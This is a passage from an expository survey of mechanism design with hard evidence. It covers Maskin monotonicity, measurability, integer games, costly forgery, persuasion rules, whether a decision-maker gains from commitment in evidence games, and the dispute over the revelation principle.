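Most of the rules described so far produce the right outcome in one equilibrium but may also have bad equilibria. These arise easily when several agents know the facts. Suppose the heads of departments A, B and C all know whether a large order went to A, to B or to neither. Management wants to give a spare budget to the department that won the order, or save the money if neither did. It asks all three heads and follows the majority. Honesty is an equilibrium, because no one can change the majority alone. For the same reason, all three saying "neither" when A won is also an equilibrium. Fining anyone who contradicts the other two does not help, because it also deters each head from departing from a shared lie.

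Two papers from 2012 worked out how evidence can help to achieve full implementation, in which every equilibrium yields the desired outcome.

### Offers that expose a shared lie

Without evidence, a designer can rule out a shared lie only by giving someone a reason to contradict it. Suppose three colleagues all report that one of them, Ana, values a free evening at $30, but she actually values it at $10. If the designer offers her $20 to work that evening, she will accept, which shows that the report was false, because she would have refused if it were true.

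Maskin (1999) built a general theory on such choices in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, which had circulated since 1977. His condition, monotonicity, applies to any two states s and s′ with different desired outcomes. Some agent must have an alternative that she likes no better than the outcome for s if s is true, but strictly prefers to that outcome if s′ is true. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022) call her a whistle-blower in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*.

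To see why full implementation needs monotonicity, take an equilibrium that yields the right outcome in s. If the agents send the same messages in s′, they get the outcome for s, which is wrong in s′. Some agent must therefore gain from a change of message in s′ that would not benefit her in s, so her preferences must differ between the two states. With at least three agents, monotonicity is also sufficient if the designer never rejects an outcome that all agents, or all but one, like best.

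Maskin's approach fails when the agents want the same things in every state, because no offer would appeal to them in one state but not in another. For example, a plaintiff wants more compensation whatever the damage was, and the head of department A wants the budget whether or not A won the order.

### Measurability

Ben-Porath and Lipman therefore add what they call a proof technology, which specifies what each agent can prove in each state. Write Eᵢ(s) for the evidence available to agent i in state s, and f(s) for the desired outcome. Measurability requires that

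if Eᵢ(s) = Eᵢ(s′) for every agent i, then f(s) = f(s′).

If the designer wants different outcomes in two states, at least one agent must be able to refute one of the states when the other is true.

If preferences are the same in every state, this condition is necessary whatever rule the designer uses. Suppose everyone has the same evidence in s and s′. Under any rule, the agents then have the same possible moves in both states and rank the results the same way, so the two states produce the same game with the same equilibria. If every equilibrium in s yields f(s) and every equilibrium in s′ yields f(s′), then f(s) must equal f(s′). The argument does not depend on normality or on how many stages the rule has.

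In the department example, suppose A's head has a signed order if A won, B's head has one if B won, and C's head never has documents. Any two of the three states then differ in at least one head's evidence, so measurability holds. If B's head never had a document either, management would have to treat "B won" and "neither won" alike.

Measurability, unlike Bull and Watson's condition for contracts, does not require a document's holder to gain from showing it. Bond had already shown that measurability can be sufficient for a court with strong enough punishments and rewards. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that it is sufficient whatever the agents' preferences, if the designer can add fines and rewards to the outcome. Their two main rules differ in how large the fines and rewards must be.

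### A document worth one dollar

The first rule works with two or more agents, who move one at a time. In the earlier example, the debtor should owe the creditor $100 only if she has not paid. The only document is the creditor's bank statement, which exists only if she has paid.

1. The creditor says "paid" or "not paid", and this settles the debt. If he says "not paid", she owes him $100.
2. The debtor accepts his claim or challenges it. If she accepts, the case ends.
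3. If she challenges, he can show the bank statement. The court then adds the following fines and rewards, which do not alter the debt.

| | Creditor said "paid" | Creditor said "not paid" |
|---|---|---|
| He shows the statement | he pays $150, she pays $150 | he pays $150, she receives $150 |
| He shows nothing | he pays $151, she receives $150 | he pays $151, she pays $150 |

In the last stage, the creditor can no longer affect the debt. Showing the statement saves him one dollar, so he shows it if he has it. The debtor therefore knows that a challenge will earn her $150 if his claim was false and cost her $150 if it was true, so she challenges only false claims. If she has paid and he says "not paid", he gains $100 but pays $150. If she has not paid and he says "paid", he gives up the debt and pays $151. In both cases he does better to tell the truth, and then nobody challenges him, shows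 a document or pays a fine.

A false "not paid" fails because the creditor shows a document that refutes it, and a false "paid" because he has no document to support it. The general version uses both tests. Each agent in turn makes a claim about the state, and the next agent can challenge it by naming a different state. The challenged agent then presents evidence. If every claim goes unchallenged, the designer can infer what evidence each agent has, and measurability ensures that only one outcome fits.

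The rule does not need normality, because each agent, like the landlord with her photographs, hears the other side before choosing her evidence.

Ben-Porath and Lipman's designer needs to know only an upper limit on what a change in the outcome could be worth to any agent. The fines must exceed that limit. If the designer is dividing up goods and every agent is due some of a divisible good, he can give an agent's share to someone else instead of fining that agent.

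With two agents, small fines can fail even if the designer uses a different rule. Suppose the court can only order the debtor to pay $100 or nothing, and cannot add a fine or reward of $50 or more. Consider an equilibrium in which the debtor has not paid and the court rightly orders her to pay. Given how the creditor plays, no move can give her an even chance of escaping the debt, because she would switch to it, saving at least $50 on average and paying less than $50 in fines. The creditor therefore gains on average whatever she does. If she has paid, he can hide the statement and play the same way, and she has no new moves. He still gains, so the court cannot ensure that he receives nothing, as he should.

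### Small rewards and the highest number

Ben-Porath and Lipman need only tiny payments when there are three or more agents and normality holds. All agents act at the same time. In the department example, each head names a state, presents evidence, requests an outcome and writes down a whole number.

- If all three name the same state and each presents all the evidence she would have in it, management chooses the outcome for that state.
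- If exactly two do so, management still follows them. But if the third head's evidence refutes their claim, each of them pays her 50 cents.
- In every other case, the head with the highest number gets the outcome she requested and 50 cents from each of the others.

Honesty is an equilibrium because nobody can refute the truth, so no one can gain by departing from it alone.

The numbers rule out disagreement in equilibrium. If the numbers decide the outcome, anyone who lost would rather have written a higher number. If two heads agree and the third does not, either of the two could gain a dollar by breaking the agreement, writing the highest number and requesting the outcome she would have gotten anyway.

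In any equilibrium, then, all three must name the same state and support it fully. If A won, they cannot support the claim "B won", because B's head has no order to show. They can all support the claim "neither won", which requires no documents. But A's head can then collect a dollar by showing her order, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium, even though management would still save the money instead of giving it to her. The same holds for any false claim that the agents can fully support and that would lead to the wrong outcome, because measurability implies that someone has additional evidence that refutes it.

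This rule needs normality, because no one hears a challenge before presenting her evidence.

| | One agent at a time | All at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents needed | two or more | three or more |
| Fines and rewards | larger than anyone's stake in the outcome | as small as the designer likes |
| Normality | not needed | needed |
| Contest over the highest number | no | yes |

Economists call this contest an integer game. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux group it with "tail-chasing mechanisms", which they find unappealing. Matthew Jackson made the standard criticism in 1992, which is that the contest eliminates bad equilibria only because there is no highest whole number, so any number can be beaten by a higher one. Real people would still have to write something down, and the theory cannot predict what they would do.

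Chen and colleagues show that a designer who can use lotteries and payments does not need the contest in Maskin's setting. Their rule has finitely many messages, and each agent reports her own preferences instead of a number. But it still requires Maskin's monotonicity, so it does not work for a plaintiff who always wants more. In 2024, Banerjee and colleagues published a rule with evidence that avoids integer games. Ben-Porath and Lipman also avoid them with a rule in which agents move one at a time, but it requires large fines, and they prove that such fines may be necessary with three agents.

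### Documents that cost more to produce in some states

Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Implementation with Evidence*, let agents produce any document in any state, at a cost that may depend on the state. Hard evidence is the special case in which, in each state, every document is either free or too costly ever to be worth producing.

Suppose three partners know whether an old machine works. They all claim that it is broken, so that the firm will sell it for scrap. Running it for a day costs $10 if it works and $50 if it is broken, including a temporary repair. The designer offers $30 to any partner who runs it for a day, so a partner who accepts gains $20 if the machine works and loses $20 if it is broken. A successful run therefore discredits the claim that the machine is broken but does not refute it, because a broken machine could also be made to run.

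Kartik and Tercieux's condition, evidence monotonicity, extends Maskin's to combinations of an outcome and a document. Let uᵢ(a, s) be the value of outcome a to agent i in state s, and cᵢ(e, s) the cost to her of producing document e. The designer first chooses a document eᵢ*(s) for each agent in each state, which must be one that costs her nothing there. Whenever f(s) and f(s′) differ, there must then be some agent i, outcome a and document e for which

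uᵢ(f(s), s) − cᵢ(eᵢ*(s), s) ≥ uᵢ(a, s) − cᵢ(e, s)

and

uᵢ(f(s), s′) − cᵢ(eᵢ*(s), s′) < uᵢ(a, s′) − cᵢ(e, s′).

The agent has no reason to switch to a and e if the claim s is true, but gains by switching if the truth is s′. In the machine example, the agent gets 0 without switching. Switching yields 30 − 50 = −20 if the machine is broken and 30 − 10 = 20 if it works.

Kartik and Tercieux prove that full implementation requires this condition. It is also sufficient with three or more agents if, whatever the outcome, at least two of them would prefer something else. Their proof also uses an integer game.

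The condition can hold for one lie and fail for its opposite. Suppose the partners claim that a broken machine works. Running it for a day costs more than it would if their claim were true, so any reward that would tempt a lying partner to run it would also tempt an honest one. The designer could demand a run from everyone who says that the machine works, but honest partners would then have to pay for it. Kartik and Tercieux do not allow such costs in equilibrium, though they recognise that allowing them would make more outcome functions possible. They find the same problem in hiring when the only evidence is education that does not raise productivity and costs abler workers less. Such education can expose workers who understate their ability but not those who exaggerate it, so an employer cannot always give a job to the ablest worker at a wage equal to her productivity.

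Kartik and Tercieux also consider agents who slightly dislike lying. A statement about the state then works as evidence, because the speaker minds making it only if it is false. Suppose everyone tells the same lie. If the rule lets one agent switch to the truth without changing the outcome, she will do so to avoid lying. With three or more agents and enough disagreement about what is best, the designer can then implement any outcome function. It is enough for one agent in each state to have this dislike. Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen independently found a similar result, and Hitoshi Matsushima had published related ones in 2008. But an equally slight reluctance to contradict one's colleagues could cancel the motive to tell the truth.

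Hard evidence also helps only if the designer can reward the person who shows it. Suppose the head of department A doesn't want the budget because it would mean more work. If everyone says "neither won", she already has the outcome she likes best. Unless management can offer her something more, she won't show the signed order. Ben-Porath and Lipman avoid this problem by assuming the designer can always add a payment.

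### Why forgery need not matter

So far, Ben-Porath and Lipman's agents could not present false documents. Now suppose that anyone can forge any document for $5. Ben-Porath and Lipman prove that both of their rules still work if the reward for showing a document is less than the cost of forging one. This holds however small that cost is, even when a $100 debt depends on the document.

In the debtor example, the creditor can show a bank statement only after his claim has determined what is owed. Forging one would save him one dollar but cost him five. So he still shows a statement only if it is real, and the debtor still knows when to challenge him.

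With three department heads, a forger might try to refute a true claim or support a false one. Suppose neither department won and all three heads say so. A's head could forge an order that contradicts the others, but the forgery would cost her $5 and earn her only $1. Now suppose all three say that A won, and A's head has forged an order to support the claim. If she leaves out the forgery, the other two still agree on the claim and she still gets the budget, so she would rather save the $5. Without the forgery, the false claim lacks full support, and the others have reason to break the agreement.

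Costly forgery is an example of Kartik and Tercieux's more general idea, which requires only that a document cost more to produce when the claim it supports is false, not that it be impossible to produce.

The reward must be smaller than the cost of forgery, however, so the designer needs some idea of that cost. It must also be larger than the cost of showing genuine documents, which Ben-Porath and Lipman assume is zero. If the creditor had to pay his bank $3 for a copy of a real statement, a reward of $1 would be too small, but $4 would be enough.

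The fines and rewards must also be credible, even though nobody pays them in equilibrium. Suppose the creditor truthfully says "not paid" and the debtor challenges him. If the creditor shows nothing, he pays $151 and the debtor pays $150. If he shows a forged statement, he pays $150 and she receives $150, so she could pay him well to forge one. The rule works only if the two cannot make such a deal.

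Both of Ben-Porath and Lipman's rules work even if agents do not know one another's preferences, but they require everyone to know the state. Suppose the debtor is 99 per cent sure that her payment arrived, and the creditor says "not paid". She should challenge him only if she still thinks it more likely than not that he is lying. But if she reasons that a creditor would be unlikely to risk a $150 fine, she may conclude that the payment went astray and accept his claim, so he can get away with lying.

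Chen and colleagues point to work from 2003 and 2012 on this weakness in rules without evidence. Many such rules avoid the need for Maskin's condition by relying on people to respond sensibly even to moves that should never occur. If the rules must also work when people have small doubts about the state, Maskin's condition becomes necessary again. The criticism applies less to Ben-Porath and Lipman's simultaneous rule, in which nobody has to interpret an unexpected claim before acting. They also show that, under normality, measurability implies Maskin's condition if the evidence is treated as part of the outcome.

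## 2017 to 2019: does the decision-maker need to bind herself?

The rules in the last few sections depend on commitment, whereas the car buyer in the 1981 models promises nothing. Commitment can't hurt a decision-maker, because she can always commit to doing what she would have done anyway. But in a large class of problems with evidence, she does just as well without it.

### A listener with time for one fact

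Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a speaker who wants a listener to say yes whatever the facts are. Suppose a job applicant describes her performance in two earlier jobs, and the employer has time to call only one of her former bosses. Her scores for the two jobs are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The employer wants to hire her if the scores add up to at least 1. He cannot fine her for lying, so he looks for the rule that leads to the fewest mistakes.

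If the employer always calls the applicant's first boss and hires her when that boss's score is at least 1/2, he is wrong 1/4 of the time. If he instead lets her choose which boss he calls and hires her when that boss's score is at least 2/3, he is wrong 1/6 of the time. He then rejects good applicants whose scores are both below 2/3, and hires some bad ones who have one high score and one very low one.

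Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. Their proof uses groups of three applicants. In one such group, the employer should hire an applicant with scores of 0.6 and 0.6 and reject two others, one with 0.6 and 0.27 and the other with 0.27 and 0.6. Whenever the good applicant gets the job after a call to one boss, one of the other two could have made the same claims and passed the same check. The probabilities of a mistake about these three applicants therefore add up to at least 1. There are enough separate groups of this kind that any rule's total probability of a mistake is at least 1/6.

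The employer would follow this rule even if he had promised nothing. Suppose the applicant names the boss who will report her higher score, h. The employer then knows that the other score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and h. For h of at least 1/2, the chance that the two add up to at least 1 is

(2h − 1) / h,

which reaches one half exactly when h is 2/3. He therefore wants to hire her above that score and reject her below it. Glazer and Rubinstein show that in their model there is always a best rule that the listener would want to follow in this way.

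Sometimes the best rule uses a coin toss. Suppose two witnesses have each given one of three versions of events, all nine combinations are equally likely, and the judge wants to release the suspect only if the versions differ. He has time to question only one witness, and hearing that version alone would not help him decide. So he asks the suspect's lawyer to state both versions and tosses a coin to decide whom to question. If the witnesses agree, the lawyer has to misstate one version to get the suspect released, and the judge catches the lie half the time. The judge makes a mistake with probability 1/6, compared with at least 2/9 without the coin.

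In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) let the speaker choose which facts to show. Each of five facts is equally likely to support her or not, and the listener wants to agree if at least three do. She can show only two. If any two supporting facts persuade him, he is wrong in the 10 of 32 cases where exactly two support her. If he also requires the two facts to be neighbours, such as the second and third, he is wrong in only 5.

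Another rule reduces the number of mistakes to 4. The listener puts three of the facts in one group and two in another, and agrees only if the speaker shows him two supporting facts from the same group. A speaker with three or more supporting facts always has such a pair, while a speaker with exactly two has one in only four cases. Even a listener who hasn't committed to this rule should agree when he sees such a pair, because he will be right in 16 of the 20 cases where the speaker has one.

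However, a listener who accepts any two facts is also behaving sensibly, since he is right in 16 of 26 cases. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the listener has no reason to break the best rule once the speaker has spoken, but without commitment, the speaker and listener might still settle on the worse rule of accepting any two facts.

### The professor and the dean

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, found conditions under which the decision-maker doesn't need commitment even to reach the best equilibrium. In their main example, a professor negotiates her salary with a dean. She wants as much as possible, while he wants to pay her what she is worth, so he minimizes the squared difference between her salary and her worth. With probability 1/2 she has no evidence and is worth 60 on average (say, in thousands of dollars). With probability 1/4 she has good evidence, such as an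 accepted paper, and is worth 90. With probability 1/4 she has bad evidence, such as a rejection letter, and is worth 30. She can hide evidence but cannot forge it.

Without commitment, a professor with good evidence shows it and gets 90. One with bad evidence hides it, as in Dye's model of silence. The dean therefore pays a silent professor

(0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50.

Professors with no evidence get 10 less than they are worth, and those with bad evidence get 20 more.

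Suppose instead that the dean announces the salaries in advance. He would like to pay 30 for bad evidence, but a professor will show it only if staying silent would not earn a higher salary. The table compares some salary rules under which good evidence earns 90.

| Salary for bad evidence | Salary for silence | What a professor with bad evidence gets | Dean's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
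| 30 | 60 | 60, by hiding it | 225 |
| 30 | 50 | 50, by hiding it | 150 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 either way | 150 |
| 55 | 50 | 55, by showing it | 206.25 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 either way | 450 |

The dean would have to pay professors with bad evidence more than those with none to treat the two groups differently, although professors with bad evidence are worth less. Narrowing that gap always reduces his error, so he does best to pay both groups the same salary x. His average squared error is then 150 + 0.75(x − 50)², which is lowest at x = 50. A professor's rejection letter would refute her claim to have no evidence, but paying her enough to show it would add more to the dean's error than the information would remove.

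### When the result holds

Hart and colleagues prove the general result for a single agent under these conditions:

- Every type of the agent wants the highest possible reward.
- Whatever the decision-maker believes about the agent, there is one reward he considers best, and he likes others less the further they move from it in either direction.
- The agent can always show all her evidence, and Green and Laffont's nested range condition holds.
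- The decision-maker chooses a definite reward, not a lottery.

More evidence does not have to mean a higher value. If it always does, the agent reveals everything.

Bad equilibria can still exist. Suppose one in five of the professors with good evidence also has bad evidence and is worth 42, while the others in this group are worth 102. Their average is still 90. In one equilibrium, nobody shows anything and everyone gets 60. If a professor did show an accepted paper, the dean would assume she was hiding a rejection letter and offer her less than 60.

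To exclude such equilibria, Hart and colleagues consider only what they call truth-leaning equilibria. In these equilibria, an agent who would do just as well by telling the whole truth tells it, and a decision-maker who sees evidence that no one was expected to show takes it to be the whole truth. The dean would then pay 102 for the accepted paper, so its owner would show it and the bad equilibrium would no longer hold. Hart and colleagues justify these assumptions by supposing that agents get a tiny bonus for honesty and occasionally reveal everything by accident.

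They prove that a given type's reward is the same in every truth-leaning equilibrium and under the best rule with commitment. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, an agent hides evidence only to pass for a type worth more than she is. Since she can show everything that type can show, a rule could separate the two only by paying her more than the better type, which is the same problem the dean faced. The proof assumes the decision-maker can choose any number as the reward. If only a few fixed rewards are available, a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist.

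Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to silence. American courts cannot hold a defendant's silence against him, which is a commitment to ignore information. Since a court gains nothing from commitment in their model, they conclude that courts should be free to draw inferences from silence. The argument depends on the assumption that a court cares only about fitting the punishment to the crime, which leaves out, for instance, any wish to protect suspects from pressure to talk.

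### Several agents competing for one prize

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extended the result to several agents, such as departments that all want the one job a dean has to give. They assume normality, which means each agent can show all her evidence. They also assume that one agent's type reveals nothing about another's, and that no agent's preferences depend on the others' types.

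All types of an agent must agree on which outcomes are equally good, but some may want more of what others want less of. For example, a manager may be assigning a task that some employees want and others hope to avoid. The decision-maker's payoff must be a weighted sum of the agents' payoffs, where each weight depends only on that agent's type and may be negative. She may also care about the outcome itself.

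Under these assumptions, the decision-maker can achieve the best result without committing in advance or randomizing. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove this by imagining a separate game with each agent, in which the decision-maker only estimates how valuable it would be to favour that agent. For example, a department that wants the job wants this estimate to be as high as possible, whatever the other departments do. It therefore shows the same evidence in the real game as in the imaginary one.

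Suppose the value of giving the job to each department is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. History has proof of its value with probability 0.5 and physics with probability 0.9. These are the same numbers as for two of the sellers in Dye's model, so the dean should value a silent history department at 0.41 and a silent physics department at 0.24. History gets the job unless physics proves a value above 0.41. If it does, the job goes to whichever department proves the higher value. Ben-Porath and colleagues call this a favoured-agent mechanism. History is the favoured agent because it is less likely to have proof, so its silence is weaker evidence of a low value.

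If physics proves a value of 0.35, history still gets the job, even if it is hiding proof that its own value is only 0.1. The dean would like to know about that proof, but the only reward he could offer history for revealing it is a better chance of getting the job.

The mechanism is also robust, meaning that each department does best to report honestly and show all its evidence even if it knows what the others will say and show. Departments therefore don't need to know anything about one another's evidence, and they can speak in any order, unlike the landlord, who had to hear the tenant before choosing her photograph.

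Robustness can fail if the departments' values are related. In an example from the paper's supplement, Ben-Porath and colleagues consider a department that may be poor, middling or excellent, where only a middling one can prove what it is. Poor departments nearly always face a weak rival and excellent ones a strong rival, so if the department shows nothing, the dean gives it the job only when its rival is strong. A middling department usually faces a weak rival, so it shows its proof to win the job. If it knew its rival was strong, it would hide the proof and be taken for excellent.

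A favoured agent also appears in problems where agents have no documents but the decision-maker can pay to check what they say. Ben-Porath and colleagues show how to find the best rule for some of these problems by solving a corresponding problem with evidence. But their result on commitment doesn't automatically carry over to problems with checking. If the threat of a check makes everyone honest, the decision-maker already knows what the check will find, so she would rather not pay for it.

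### Promises that do help

Commitment can help if different types want different things. Hart and colleagues change the dean's problem so that the professor is equally likely to have no evidence, in which case she is worth 60, or bad evidence, in which case she is worth 30. With no evidence she still wants as much as possible, but with bad evidence she wants a salary as close as possible to 50, perhaps because a higher one brings duties she dislikes. Without commitment, the dean pays 30 for bad evidence and between 45 and 60 for silence, so a professor with bad evidence hides it and everyone gets 45, which is wrong by 15 for both types. If the dean instead commits to paying 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence, a professor with bad evidence reveals it, because 30 is 20 away from her ideal and 75 is 25 away. The dean then pays her exactly what she is worth and overpays only the professor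 with no evidence, by 15. He needs commitment because, once he knows that a silent professor has no evidence, he would rather pay her 60.

A decision-maker can also need commitment to make a threat credible, for the same reason. Take the firm whose first-aiders want the day shift and whose forklift drivers want the night shift, but which needs the opposite. Suppose it can also dismiss people. If it could commit to dismissing anyone who showed only a staff card, every employee would show her certificate or licence and work the shift she disliked. But the firm loses more by dismissing an employee than by putting her on the wrong shift, so without commitment it would never carry out the threat, and employees would show only their staff cards. The supplement by Ben-Porath and colleagues contains an example with this structure, which violates their assumption that all types agree on which outcomes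 are equally good.

Even if all types want the same thing, a promise can help when the decision-maker can reward bad news with something other than the prize. Suppose a city wants to give parking permits only to residents without a garage. Half of the residents have a garage and can prove it, but the others cannot prove that they have none. A permit is worth $100 to anyone, and the city values each right decision at $100 and each wrong one at −$100. If it promises $100 to anyone who proves that she has a garage, it can give permits to everyone else and gain $50 per resident on average after the payments. Without commitment, it would keep the money once a resident had shown her proof, so residents with garages would stay silent and the city would gain nothing on average. Ben-Porath and colleagues use a similar example to show why their result requires the decision-maker's payoff to be a weighted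 sum of the agents' payoffs. The dean, by contrast, can reward bad evidence only with the salary he is trying to get right.

A dislike of lying also makes commitment useful. With the original three types of professor, suppose that one with bad evidence would give up as much as 15 in salary to avoid hiding it. Without commitment, she still hides it, because silence pays at least 20 more than the 30 she would get for showing it. If the dean can commit, he can announce a salary of 40 for bad evidence and 55 for silence. She then shows the evidence, and his average squared error falls from 150 to 37.5. He has to commit to this rule because he would otherwise pay her only 30 after seeing the rejection letter.

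According to Bates White, an economic consulting firm, a laboratory study of evidence games by Elif Osun and Erkut Ozbay found that commitment made a difference, although theory predicted it would not. Osun and Ozbay attribute the result to people's aversion to lying.

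## Did the revelation principle fail? The dispute from 2017 to 2026

An economist looking for the best rule, with or without commitment, first has to narrow down the rules worth considering. The revelation principle does this when agents can make claims but have no evidence. After Green and Laffont found cases in which only a rule that leads some agents to lie works, many economists who studied evidence assumed the nested range condition or normality before they looked for a best rule. In 2017, Strausz argued that the principle had never failed and that Green and Laffont had left the evidence out of their description of an outcome.

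### Counting the document as part of the outcome

In Green and Laffont's model, an outcome is what the agent gets, such as Low or High. Strausz's outcomes also specify which document or restricted claim she must present. In the three-type example, where types 1 and 2 can each exaggerate by one step, Strausz's designer first lets the agent say freely which type she is. If she says 1, she gets Low and must make the restricted claim "1". If she says 2 or 3, she gets High and must make the restricted claim "3". Type 2 can now report honestly because she can make the claim "3". Type 1 would also like to get High, but she cannot make that claim.

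To fit this into the ordinary theory, Strausz treats an impossible action as a possible one with an extremely low payoff, an idea he takes from John Harsanyi's 1967 work. A man with $10 can say that he has $20, but producing the $20 would lower his payoff by more than he could gain from it. All types then have the same actions and differ only in their payoffs from them, so the usual proof applies. Whoever reports a type must present what that type presented under the old rule, so a false report gives nobody an outcome they could not have reached before. This holds however the types' documents overlap, so Strausz needs neither the nested range condition nor normality.

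He also found two problems with Green and Laffont's rules that honesty alone would not solve. Suppose High means getting an office, there are two offices, one facing north and one facing south, and nobody cares which she gets. The designer wants to put type 2 in the north office and type 3 in the south one. Both types have to claim "3" to distinguish themselves from type 1, so the designer cannot tell them apart from that claim alone. The designer can tell them apart if they may also add a word that any type is allowed to say.

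The designer may also need to forbid a claim. Suppose type 1 prefers High, types 2 and 3 prefer Low, and the designer wants to give each type the outcome she dislikes. Types 1 and 2 can both claim "2". If that claim brings High, type 1 will make it, and if it brings Low, type 2 will. If the designer forbids it, type 1 has to claim "1" and the other two have to claim "3", so he can give all three the outcomes he wants.

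When agents have no evidence and can all send any message, a designer never needs to forbid one. He can respond to an unwanted message as he would to a wanted one, which gives nobody a new option. With evidence, an agent who can send the unwanted message may be unable to send the wanted one, so responding to both in the same way may give that agent a new option. Strausz concludes that the real difference is that evidence makes communication harder to restrict.

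### Who decides what the agent shows?

Strausz's contracts force the agent to present her evidence. He concedes that this may be too coercive in some settings, since many legal systems recognise a right to remain silent. Bull and Watson had already insisted that only the person who finds the rare coin can decide whether to show it.

Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz therefore distinguish between controllable evidence, which a contract can bind the agent to present, and evidence that she is free to present or withhold. Both cases fit the general version of the revelation principle that Myerson published in 1982, which covers agents who have private information and also take actions. There, the agent reports her type, the designer recommends an action, and no other strategy may leave her better off than reporting honestly and following the recommendation.

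| | Controllable evidence | Freely presented evidence |
|---|---|---|
| After the agent reports her type | a contract fixes the outcome and the item she must show | the designer recommends an item, and the outcome depends on what she shows |
| What must be in her interest | honesty | honesty and following the recommendation |
| If she shows something else | she breaks the contract and a court punishes her | the designer has to respond with one of his own outcomes |

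Control would help the firm that could not assign its day and night shifts as it wished. With control, it could choose to offer only contracts that require a first-aid certificate or a forklift licence, so no employee could show just her staff card. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz prove that control can help only in this way when there is a single agent and the rules involve no chance. The designer could then achieve anything that control allows by banning certain items and letting the agent choose freely among the rest.

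For such rules, the recommendation is also unnecessary when the agent presents evidence freely, because she can work out from the rule which item to show. This leaves the static rule from Bull and Watson's weak revelation result, in which the agent reports her type and attaches some evidence.

With several agents, the recommendation can matter. In the rental deposit dispute, the adjudicator would ask the landlord to photograph the room that the tenant denies damaging. She may learn from the request that the tenant has lied, and such a lie should never occur in equilibrium. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz warn that the usual definition of equilibrium does not require people to act sensibly after such a lie. In this example the landlord would still act sensibly, because her photograph wins her the deposit.

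### An interpreter for two languages

Bull and Watson's interpreter example shows what the newer approach can add when normality fails. X speaks French, Z speaks German and Y speaks both, but the interview has time for only one language test. Suppose the firm now has a job that needs both languages and others that need only one. Everyone values the two-language job at 4, a one-language job at 3 and no job at 0. The firm wants to give Y the two-language job and X and Z one-language jobs.

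No fixed test can stop both X and Z from passing for Y, but a coin toss like the one for the job applicant's two papers can. Whoever claims both languages learns only after making the claim which test she must take, and gets no job unless she passes that one. Y always passes. X passes half the time, so the lie is worth

½ · 4 + ½ · 0 = 2

to him, less than the 3 he gets by telling the truth. The same goes for Z.

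A fixed list of the types X can claim to be cannot describe this situation, because whether he poses as Y depends on what he would risk. If a one-language job were worth only 1, he would pose as Y anyway, and the coin would not help. The newer approach handles this with an ordinary comparison between 3 and 2. Bull and Watson's three-stage mechanism, in which a private message comes before the evidence, could already accommodate such a rule, and Deneckere and Severinov gave a similar example in 2008. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz showed that these mechanisms are cases of Myerson's principle.

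Now suppose the firm has only the two-language job. X would get nothing by telling the truth, so he loses nothing by taking a test he may fail. Whatever the odds of each test, X or Z gains by lying, so the firm cannot hire Y while rejecting both. If the firm can control evidence, it can require each applicant who claims both languages to sign a contract to pass whichever test the coin selects or pay a penalty.

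With such contracts and large enough penalties, normality is unnecessary when there is only one agent. The designer asks for one item, chosen at random from everything the reported type would have. An agent who lacks any of those items risks the penalty, so the designer only has to worry about lies for which the agent has every item. The incentive constraints are then the same as under normality.

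However, the penalty may have to be very large. Suppose a liar lacks one of *k* items, gains *v* if she gets away with the lie and loses *c* if she does not. The designer deters her only if *c* is at least (*k* − 1)*v*. With two items, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain, and with ten it must be at least nine times as large. Ben-Porath and colleagues' doubts about large fines apply here too, so this way of doing without normality is more convincing in theory than in practice.

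### Honest words and false documents

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, independently made a similar argument about documents that people can falsify at a cost. They distinguish what an applicant writes on her CV, which costs nothing, from the certificate she submits, which is expensive to fake. If the submission counts as an action, Myerson's principle again guarantees that the designer can get honest reports, but not that the documents will be honest. The best rule may even require a falsified one.

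In their example, a college wants every applicant except those who have low scores and don't like football. Faking a high score takes effort that exactly cancels the value of a place. Under one of their rules, a low scorer who says she likes football always gets in, but three times out of four she must submit a fake high score. A low scorer who says she doesn't like football submits her real score and gets in one time in four. Both expect a quarter of the value of a place, so neither gains by posing as the other. The college could keep out all the low scorers it doesn't want by demanding a fake score from every low-scoring football fan, but applicants would then put more effort into faking.

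The same description fits the seller who dyes decent produce to make it look fresh. She can truthfully tell the buyer that the produce is decent, and he can ask her to deliver a crate that looks fresh, but she still has to pay for the dye. Kephart and Conitzer's answer to the question of when a designer can do without false documents therefore still holds.

Perez-Richet and Skreta also found that reports are often unnecessary. If there are only two outcomes and the college asks each type of applicant for a definite score, it can do at least as well by attaching a chance of admission to each score and letting applicants choose which score to submit. Reports may help when the college randomizes which score it requests, as in the football example.

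### What normality still buys

Both sides accept Green and Laffont's theorem for the rules they considered, and both accept that a bare report cannot replace a document. The modeler chooses whether to treat the document as a message, an action or part of the outcome, and whether "truthful" refers only to the agent's words or also to her documents. But whether a contract can bind her to show a document is a question of fact, and the answer changes what the designer can achieve. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz point out that it may also be a political question, because it depends on which contracts the courts enforce. The problem of bad equilibria that Whitmeyer examined remains whichever model is chosen.

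Myerson's principle does not specify which evidence the designer should ask each type to present. If twenty types can each show any one of ten documents, there are 10²⁰ ways to assign a document to each type, even without random requests. Under normality, the designer can ask each type for her maximal evidence. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz prove that whenever normality fails and evidence is freely presented, there are preferences and desired outcomes for which the designer has to request evidence at random.

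Even under normality, the designer may need to randomize his response to irregular evidence. Suppose a firm has three shifts and three types of employee, each of whom can prove her type or show only a staff card. Each type values her favourite shift at 3, her second choice at 2 and her last choice at 0, and each shift is the favourite of a different type. The firm wants to give every employee her second choice. If it always put employees who showed only a staff card on the same shift, the type who liked that shift best would hide her proof to get 3 instead of 2. But if it picks their shift at random, with equal probability, hiding the proof is worth only (3 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.67, so every type does better by proving her type.

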